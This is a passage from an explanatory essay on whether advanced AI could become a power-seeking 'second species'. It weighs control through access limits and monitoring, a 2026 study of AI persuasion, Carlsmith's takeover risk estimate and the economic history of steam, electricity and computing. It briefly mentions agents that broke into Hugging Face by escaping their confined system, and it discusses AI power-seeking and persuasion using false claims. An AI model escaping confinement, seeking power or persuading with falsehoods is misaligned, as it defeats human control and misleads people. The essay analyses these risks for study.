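In theory, then, one company could have more research labour than every country combined. The calculation assumes that every copy can do the whole job, including the parts AI still does poorly, and that there are enough chips and electricity, which people own and can withhold. Thinking ten times faster also doesn't make a crop grow or a patient recover any sooner. A million copies of one model are much less varied than a million people. If one copy has a blind spot, like KataGo's for certain formations in Go, they all have it, so a single trick could defeat all of them.

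Grace also warns that scale matters. About a hundred thousand people spent several years building the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann wouldn't have finished the work in an afternoon. AI systems would need to be roughly as numerous as the people in a society to match what it can do, and copying could produce that many.

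The calculation also leaves out supervision. Ten million workers produce 400 million hours of work in a 40-hour week. If a person needs an hour to check every 20 hours of work, the checking takes 20 million hours, or 500,000 people working full time. The company would save a lot of money by checking less.

### Power depends on access

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to the second species argument is that an intelligent system can do nothing in the world without some means of acting. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review of their essay, they think people and organisations will keep control by limiting what AI systems may do, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They point to methods that already work in other dangerous settings, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs, monitoring what it does and having it stop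 automatically when something goes wrong.

Grace reaches a similar conclusion from the cultural explanation. How much power people get from their society depends on whether they can vote, own property or hold office, and AI systems may get none of these rights. If an AI does valuable work, the payment goes to its owner. An AI with no money or legal standing could not easily build influence gradually, even if it were better than any human at its job. She allows that this could change in the long run as systems become more powerful.

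The reply is that people will hand over access even if nobody tricks them, because it is profitable. Hendrycks argues that cautious companies tend to lose to rivals that leave more decisions to AI, and the supervision figures above suggest how strong the temptation could be. Each extra permission may look sensible to the person who grants it, even if nobody would have agreed to all of them at once.

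Stock markets show that people can restrain the machines they give power to, but also that this power can be hard to take back. Traders let computer programs buy and sell because people were too slow. On 6 May 2010 the programs reacted to one another's sales, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% within the day before recovering most of the loss in minutes. Prices began to rise after an automatic five-second pause in one of the main futures markets. American regulators soon brought in similar pauses for individual shares, but they did not take trading back from the programs, which by then would have been very expensive.

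The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since well-designed limits worked and people remained in control. But trading programs don't try to get around a pause, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped the confined system they started in.

### How persuasive AI already is

As the calculator shows, only some abilities bring power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists six that could help a machine take over: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, winning people over, hacking, developing technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to that part of the book, Bostrom counts one of these as a superpower only if the machine is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined, which is a far higher standard than beating a human champion.

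An AI system that can persuade people could gain access that nobody intended it to have, and researchers can measure persuasion directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a proposed British policy, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person trying to change their minds. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

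| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

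The AI seems to have won mainly by writing faster and saying more. It replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the groups the number of claims closely predicted how much opinions moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The result suggests that a fast AI can win an argument without being right, but not that it has unusual insight into human nature.

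In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also found no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to a stranger, and nobody knows whether an AI would do as well against a trusted friend or in a face-to-face conversation.

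The experiments are good evidence that AI has passed human experts at persuasion, one ability that matters for power, but weaker evidence that AI systems will gain power themselves. The AI argued for whatever the researchers told it to, and Hackenburg and colleagues worry mostly about the people who will give such instructions. A wealthy campaign could buy more persuasion than its opponents. An AI company could decide which causes its models will argue for, and so might become very powerful long before any AI does.

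### Living beside someone stronger

Great inequality of power doesn't always lead to subjugation. Luxembourg has an army of about a thousand soldiers and borders both France and Germany, but neither threatens it. Humans have also protected the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes, which numbered only about 250 in the early 1980s, and by 2016 there were more than 600.

These examples are less comforting than they first appear. Germany invaded Luxembourg in 1914 and again in 1940. Luxembourg is safe now because it belongs to a military alliance, and because its neighbours trade profitably with it and don't want to conquer it. The gorillas depend on people who care about them. Weaker parties can do well when the stronger party cares about them, needs them or fears what others would do in their defence. If AI systems became much more powerful than people, at least one of these conditions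 would have to hold for people to do well. So far, developers can try to build in only the first, by making AI systems that care about people.

Hinton takes this possibility seriously. On BBC radio in December 2024, he said he knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. His one example was a baby controlling its mother, which he said took a lot of evolution to make possible. This is why he wants companies to make AI systems that care about people.

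### Hinton's estimate and Huang's objection

In the same interview Hinton put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. It is a personal judgement, and he didn't claim to have calculated it. Carlsmith did try to calculate something similar. His 2021 report splits the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the steps before it have happened:

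1. By 2070, people can build highly capable agents that make and carry out plans, at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It is much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these agents do seek power and cause enormous damage (65%).
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
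6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. The two lowest figures are for the third step, about goals, and the fifth, about control. Doubling both would give about 20%, the top of Hinton's range, and halving both would give little more than 1%. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Hinton was talking about extinction and people could lose power permanently without dying out. But the result depends heavily on questions about goals and control that benchmarks don't settle.

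Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks such numbers are absurd. In a July 2026 interview, he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Index.vn's *Jensen Huang criticizes doomsday AI predictions by industry leaders* reports that he has also called a 20% chance of catastrophe "ridiculous", though he seems to have been responding to a similar estimate by Elon Musk, not Hinton's. He has also dismissed the fear that AI will replace humans as the apex species, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never going to happen'*.

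TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* describes one of Huang's reasons, that nobody today has any reasonable ability to build a "god AI". That may be true, but it doesn't answer a forecast about the next thirty years. He also argues that exaggerated fear does harm, and he told Axios that an overreaction in Washington could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive position. That harm would be real, although a good part of it would fall on Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on. His accusation in Fortune's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (2026) hardly applies to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

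Huang has a stronger point if he means that nobody can verify a figure like 20%, but the same is true of the near-zero figure he needs to justify ignoring the risk. Ngo borrows an analogy from Russell to explain why an uncertain threat can still justify preparation. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people would be wise to prepare even if they doubted that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile. Ngo adds that the analogy shouldn't be applied to a chance far below 1%. To show that preparation is a waste of effort, Huang would have to argue that the risk is that small, not just call 20% ridiculous.

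## How large were the changes that AI is compared with?

People who reject the idea that advanced AI is a smarter species usually compare it with steam power, electricity, the internet or the Industrial Revolution. These comparisons are useful only if readers know how large the earlier changes were. Economic historians have tried to measure them and found that growth during the Industrial Revolution was much slower than commonly thought.

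### Growth before and after the Industrial Revolution

For most of history, output per person hardly grew. The economist Angus Maddison, who assembled the best-known global estimates, put growth between 1500 and 1820 at about 0.05% a year. At that rate, someone who lived to 70 would have seen output per person rise by less than 4%. Growth rose to about 0.5% a year between 1820 and 1870, 1.3% between 1870 and 1913, and 2.9% between 1950 and 1973. By 2001 the average person produced about nine times as much as in 1820.

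Britain industrialised first, but its economy grew slowly to begin with. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Later research has put the figure much lower. The table compares estimates by two economic historians, Robert Allen in *Engels' pause* (2009) and Nicholas Crafts in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). Real wages are wages adjusted for the cost of living.

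| Growth a year in Britain | Output per worker, Allen | Output per worker, Crafts | Real wages, Allen | Real wages, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1800 (Allen from 1760, Crafts from 1770) | 0.26% | 0.43% | 0.39% | 0.30% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.31% | 0.00% | 0.15% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.92% | 0.86% | 1.01% |

They disagree about when growth sped up, but neither finds output per worker growing much faster than 1% a year before 1860. One reason is that the famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of workers, while farming and most services had changed little.

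Growth of 0.3% or 0.4% was still a considerable achievement, because the population was rising quickly. Population growth was about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770, and 1.13% a year over the next fifty years. The older economy could support population growth of only about 0.5% a year before wages began to fall. Crafts calculates that in the older economy, this increase in population would have cut real wages by about 25%, but they rose by about 12%. Invention also continued instead of fading as it had after earlier bursts.

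### The lag in wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused British industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen thinks Engels was largely right about the period he described. According to the estimates Allen uses, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

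Allen argues that the new technology made capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) more valuable, so profits rose. Factory owners saved much of the profit and invested it in more equipment. Wages began to keep pace with output around the middle of the century, once there was enough equipment for the new methods.

Crafts thinks this exaggerates the gap. He says the 46% should be 39%, and points out that other historians' estimates of the rise in wages over the same period go as high as 46.5%. He also disputes Allen's estimate that workers' share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, and thinks it rose to 60% instead.

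That second disagreement is mostly about prices. Cotton cloth and other manufactured goods were getting cheaper, and Britain exported a lot of them, while workers spent much of their pay on food. Wages could therefore keep up with the value of what workers produced even as their buying power lagged behind output. Crafts argues that comparing wages with the value of output is the right way to measure workers' share of income. Buying power is a better measure of how well workers lived, and even Crafts finds that it grew more slowly than output per worker. Someone born in 1770 who lived to 70 would have seen output per worker rise by 44%, while average real earnings rose by 27%, or about a third of a percent a year.

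Some workers did far worse than the average. Handloom weavers at first gained from mechanisation, because spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a good precedent for the collapse of particular trades, although Crafts is probably right that it is a poor one for a collapse in labour's share of income.

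### Steam

Economists estimate how much a technology contributes to growth with a method called growth accounting. They begin with the growth of output and subtract the part that comes from using more labour, capital and land, weighting each by its share of national income. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of these inputs. For Britain between 1830 and 1860, using Crafts's figures:

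2.3% − (0.6 × 1.3% for labour) − (0.3 × 2.9% for capital) − (0.1 × 0.1% for land) ≈ 0.64% a year

The remainder is the usual measure of technological progress, but it also includes better organisation, data errors and anything else the economist did not measure.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates steam's contribution to growth by adding the extra output from installing more engines to the savings as engines became cheaper to run. In factories and mines, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910. Income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income, so the additional engines added about 0.09 percentage points a year to growth. Over the same forty years, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 after inflation. With 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910, that saved about 1.8% of national output, or 0.05 points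 a year. The total is 0.14 points a year, to which Crafts adds the contribution of railways.

The next table compares his later, slightly revised figures for steam with figures for information and communications technology (ICT) in the United States, which he derived from work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
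| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 points |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| ICT, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam took about eighty years from James Watt's 1769 patent on his improved engine to make much difference, and a century to reach its peak. In 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, about 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour in Watt's design, which made them uneconomic in places with a good river. Engineers cut this to about 5 pounds in the mid-1800s with high-pressure engines, which needed much better boilers, and eventually to 2 pounds.

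Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth than ICT did in its slowest period. In total, steam contributed about 25 percentage points in the eighty years after 1830, and ICT about 27 in 28 years. The comparison somewhat overstates ICT's relative contribution, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which Crafts estimates adds nearly 0.2 points a year. His method also leaves out spillovers, the benefits that firms get from a technology without paying for them, such as the larger factories and cities that better engines made possible. It also can't measure how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people would have invested their money in something else.

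Even allowing for these gaps, steam power is unlikely to have driven the Industrial Revolution, contrary to the popular view. Crafts calls any account of British growth based mainly on steam "surely misconceived". Comparing AI with the steam engine is therefore a much more modest claim than comparing it with the Industrial Revolution.

### Electricity

The benefits of electricity also came slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer".

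A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned iron shafts under the ceilings. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. The whole system had to turn even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop an entire floor. Factories had several storeys to keep the shafts short, and managers placed machines according to how much power they needed.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, which made little sense while the old one was still usable. It also required architects and managers who knew how to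 design one.

By about 1920 electric motors provided half of factory power, and productivity in American manufacturing rose rapidly over the next decade. David attributed about half of the acceleration to electrification. Electricity took about forty years after the first power stations to produce its main boost in growth, half as long as steam took.

### Computers and the internet

David wrote about the dynamo to explain a puzzle about computers. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that computers, like electric motors, needed time to raise productivity.

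He seemed to be right. American output per hour grew by about 1.4% a year between 1974 and 1990, and by 2.4% between 1996 and 2001. ICT accounted for about three-quarters of the later figure. Crafts doubts there was much of a paradox. By his figures, ICT already accounted for half of productivity growth before 1990, and he wonders why anyone had expected more.

The boom ended around 2005. From then until the pandemic, output per hour grew by only about 1.4% a year, no faster than before the boom, even though smartphones and social media were spreading around the world.

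Robert Gordon thinks this was to be expected. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculates that US total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970, 0.57% between 1970 and 1994, 1.03% in the decade of the internet boom, and 0.40% in the next decade. He argues that electricity, the car, running water, modern chemistry and medicine changed almost everything about daily life, while computers mostly changed communication, entertainment and office work. He thinks most of the gain from computers was over once offices had replaced paper files with databases and the web.

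Gordon supports this with a thought experiment. People can either keep only what was invented up to 2002, including laptops and the web, or also keep later inventions such as the smartphone but give up running water and indoor toilets. He expects hardly anyone to choose the second option. This is persuasive about the past, but it's a bit unfair to compare the latest decade's inventions with the most valuable ones of a whole century. The thought experiment also can't show that the next technology will be as narrow as the last.

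### Foraging, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, takes a much longer view. He describes two million years of history as a few periods, or "modes", in each of which total world output doubled at a steady rate. This is his simplest version:

| Mode | When it became dominant | Time for output to double | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
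| Foraging | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 0.08% |
| Transition | 1730 | 58 years | 1.2% |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 4.7% |

These figures are for total output, and until the last few centuries nearly all of the growth came from population, with people living about as poorly as before. Farming even seems to have made life worse. DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, notes for an economic history course, that people who gave up hunting and gathering for grain became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal".

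Hanson prefers a version in which modes can overlap, so industry takes over gradually. In this version, each mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern repeated, the economy would start doubling every week or two, possibly within this century.

But that forecast rests on two transitions, and its preferred version doesn't fit recent history well. In that version, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, growing nearly 12% a year, and overtakes the older economy in 2020. World growth should therefore have been speeding up for decades, but it has slowed since the early 1970s, to around 3% a year.

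The early data are a bigger problem, because nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC. Brad DeLong, whose numbers Hanson uses, estimated it from population estimates by assuming a simple relationship between population growth and output per person. He calls the results "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Hanson also describes the data on foragers and early farmers as "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

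The population estimates are hardly better. Many come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they had nothing to base a calculation on for north-west Africa before the 19th century. Errors in such estimates can greatly change the calculated growth rate. Suppose the world had 450 million people in 1500. The population doubled about every 1,300 years if it was 200 million in the year 1, but about every 2,600 years if it was 300 million.

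Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) concludes that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits this evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He examined the evidence because some people see in it a steady acceleration that began with farming and could resume. He traced one influential set of figures, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

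The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that bad data isn't evidence against a long acceleration either. He added that growth clearly kept accelerating for centuries after 1500, when the records are better, and that a model with several separate jumps can fit almost anything because it has more numbers to adjust.

This dispute is hard to settle with the available data. Whichever side is right, the modern period is far shorter than the earlier ones and has had dramatically faster growth, as Karnofsky writes in *a note on historical economic growth*. So growth rates can change enormously, although there is no reliable pattern for predicting the next change.

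### Growth over a lifetime

Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large differences in output. Over a 70-year life, output grows by a factor of (1 + g)^70, where g is the annual growth rate.

| Growth a year | Example | Time to double | Output after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | World output per person, 1500–1820 | 1,400 years | 1.04 times |
| 0.5% | British output per worker, 1770–1840 | 140 years | 1.4 times |
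| 1.5% | | 47 years | 2.8 times |
| 2.5% | | 28 years | 5.6 times |
| 3.5% | | 20 years | 11 times |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 2.6 years | 95 million times |

If annual economic growth rose from 1.5% to 2.5%, people would have twice as much at the end of their lives as they would have had otherwise. But they would hardly notice the difference from one year to the next, because an ordinary recession changes growth by more than that.

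The last row shows why growth of 30% a year couldn't continue for a lifetime. By the end, each of ten billion people would have an income of about a trillion dollars a year. People now use about 20 trillion watts of energy, and the Earth receives almost 9,000 times as much from the Sun. If energy use grew in line with output, it would exceed that sunlight in about 35 years. Using energy ten times more efficiently would delay this by only nine years. But explosive growth wouldn't have to last long to matter. Ten years of it would multiply output by nearly 14, which is a larger increase than 70 years of growth at 3.5% would produce.

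The arithmetic also shows how vague it is to predict "another Industrial Revolution". Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, use a climate model in which output per person grows by 1.8% a year in 2100 without AI. They assume 2.1% if AI turns out to be like ICT and 4.1% if it is like the Industrial Revolution. They call the higher figure consistent with historical industrial revolutions. It is similar in that growth more than doubles, but British output per worker never grew nearly as fast as 4.1% a year between 1770 and 1860.

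Other readings are just as reasonable. On Crafts's figures, British growth rose by 0.6 percentage points between 1800–1830 and 1830–1860. Adding that to 1.8% gives 2.4%. World growth rose from 0.05% before 1820 to 1.3% in the late 19th century, a factor of 26. Multiplying 1.8% by 26 gives 47%. Someone who says that AI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution could therefore mean growth of 2.4%, 47%, or anything in between.

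### What output figures miss

Output statistics count goods and services at the prices people pay, so they leave out nearly all the value of free ones. In a 2019 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the typical American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. People tend to name a high price for giving something up, so the figure may be too large, but the true value is well above zero. Critics of Gordon's gloomy view of the internet usually point to free services. He answers that the statistics missed even more of the benefits of earlier inventions, such as clean water and electric light.

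Health is the clearest case of a change that national income understates. In 1836 Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died of an infected abscess. A course of antibiotics costing a few pounds would very likely cure it today, but he could not have bought one at any price. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the 20th century, and vaccination had eradicated it by 1980. National income rose a little because people who would have died went to work instead, but the main benefit was that they survived.

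Output is also a poor guide to power between states. In 1820, by Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of the world's output and Britain about a twentieth. Twenty years later the two countries were at war. Steam was adding only about 0.2 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth at the time, but it powered the *Nemesis*, an iron ship Britain sent to China that could go up shallow rivers against the wind and current. In January 1841 the *Nemesis* helped to destroy a fleet of Chinese war junks near Canton in a day, and the next year China had to sign a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong.

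## How large do experts expect the effect of AI to be?

Technology leaders usually describe how big AI will be by comparing it with a past technological change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at an MSNBC and Recode town hall in January 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. Bill Gates told Forbes in February 2023 that it was as important as the personal computer and the internet. Demis Hassabis told The Guardian in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times faster.

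In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He was less confident about the economy, although people often repeat his claim as one about progress in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) quotes him calling growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario".

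Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025 that the real benchmark for AI was a world economy growing at 10% a year. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce that it had reached AGI. Growth is a good test because a company can't pass it just by making an announcement. But Nadella described 10% as the kind of growth the Industrial Revolution brought, and his test is much harder to pass than that implies, since British output grew by only about 2.3% a year even between 1830 and 1860.

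All five men have a financial interest in the subject. Pichai and Hassabis work for Google, which sells AI, and Amodei's company depends on investors who expect it to become enormously valuable. Gates co-founded Microsoft, which had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI two weeks before his interview appeared. Nadella had a reason to play down announcements of AGI, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover AGI at the time, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Their forecasts may still be right, and they see new models before almost anyone else does. But their financial interests are a good reason to ask a wider group of people, and to ask them all the same question.

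### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, a statistician best known for forecasting elections, proposed a common ten-level scale for such comparisons in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. The lowest level is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 5 is a commercial success that matters within its own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers. The levels relevant to AI start at 6.

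| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes at the low end, the video recorder at the high end |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards at the low end, social media at the high end |
| 8 | A contender for technology of the century, with disruptive effects throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
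| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press and, he argues, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking humanity's position as the dominant species |

As on the Richter scale for earthquakes, each level of Silver's scale is ten times as powerful as the one below it, and inventions at each level are about ten times rarer. (On the Richter scale, each step means ten times as much shaking but about 32 times as much energy.) The level measures the size of the effect, not whether it is good. Silver thinks AI at level 10 would be either very good or very bad for people, with about even odds.

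The leaders' comparisons are far apart on this scale. Gates put AI at level 8. Pichai ranked it above one development at level 8 and another at level 9. If the Industrial Revolution was a 9, Hassabis's "ten times bigger" would be a 10. Silver reserves that level for events such as machines taking over from humans, which is presumably not what Hassabis meant.

### What the panel expects by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, has used Silver's scale to survey experts, forecasters and the public about AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 with 339 experts. Murphy and colleagues chose people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The experts answer new questions every month and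 explain their reasoning in writing. The institute also asks the same questions of about 60 superforecasters, most of whom came in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies, and about 1,400 members of the public.

Each panellist divides 100% among the levels according to how likely they think each one is for AI by 2040. The table shows the average answers from April and May 2026 reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with the remainder added in the first row.

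| AI's level in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts therefore think AI will most likely be as important as electricity or the internet, but they give it about one chance in three of being at least as important as agriculture. That is a bold forecast, because if level 9 inventions come along about once in a thousand years, as Silver's labels imply, the chance of one in any given 15 years is only about 1.5%.

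The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. The level that superforecasters most often chose as the most likely outcome rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026, when 43% of them chose it.

Most participants changed their answers only a little, even though AI systems improved so much over the period. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The whole expert panel now gives AI a 35% chance of reaching at least level 9, up from 32% in 2025.

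The panel has underestimated AI's abilities before. In the spring of 2026, its median expert expected the longest time horizon METR measured at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 3.1 hours. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier. But the panel may still be right about how much AI will change society, because that also depends on what people do with it.

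### Problems with the scale

The panel is rating AI's effect about 14 years in advance, and no instrument can measure an invention's importance the way a seismometer measures an earthquake. Ratings are uncertain even for inventions that already exist. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, at level 7, alongside credit cards. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that he polled readers on whether the blockchain mattered more than various level 6 inventions. It lost so badly that Mowshowitz moved it down to a low 6 at best.

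He also doubts that AI could reach level 9 and stop there. He thinks AI that important could probably build something smarter than people, which would soon bring AI to level 10. If he is right, most of the 24% that the panel gave to level 9 should have gone to level 10. But the panel's answer makes sense if people can keep control of very capable systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor think they can.

The examples at level 9 also have little in common. Murphy and colleagues describe it to readers as the level of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, but the printing press is a single invention, whereas the Industrial Revolution was an era full of them. If panellists judge AI as a single invention, they should compare it with the steam engine, whose effect on growth was modest. If they count everything that people might do with AI over several decades, comparing it with a whole era is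 fairer, but then electricity probably deserves a rating above 8 too.

The averages are also misleading if each level really is ten times as powerful as the last. Suppose an invention at level 8 has an impact of 1. Then level 7 is 0.1, level 9 is 10 and level 10 is 100. Counting everything below level 8 as a 7, the experts' average impact is:

0.30 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8

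That is nearly 14 times the impact of electricity, although the experts' average level is only 8.06. About four-fifths of that impact comes from the 11% chance of level 10. Hardly anyone on the panel can have meant their ratings so exactly, which is a reason not to do much arithmetic with them. Still, an average of about 8 is a poor summary of the experts' views, because many of them expect an effect like the internet's while seriously worrying about, or hoping for, a far bigger one.

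Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions ask what a panel of experts will later judge to have happened, so that the answers can be checked. But a 30% chance that most experts will agree that something happened is different from a forecast that 30% of them will say it did. After readers found an error involving this kind of question, the institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the project.

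### What economists expect for growth

Growth forecasts avoid most of these problems because government statisticians will eventually publish the actual growth figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for the United States, collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

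They first described three ways that AI might develop by 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a good assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere that people can.
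- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios described what AI could do, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants had to work out how much people would use it. On average, economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress.

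The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Karger and colleagues group the people at AI companies and the policy researchers together as "AI experts".

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
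| 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

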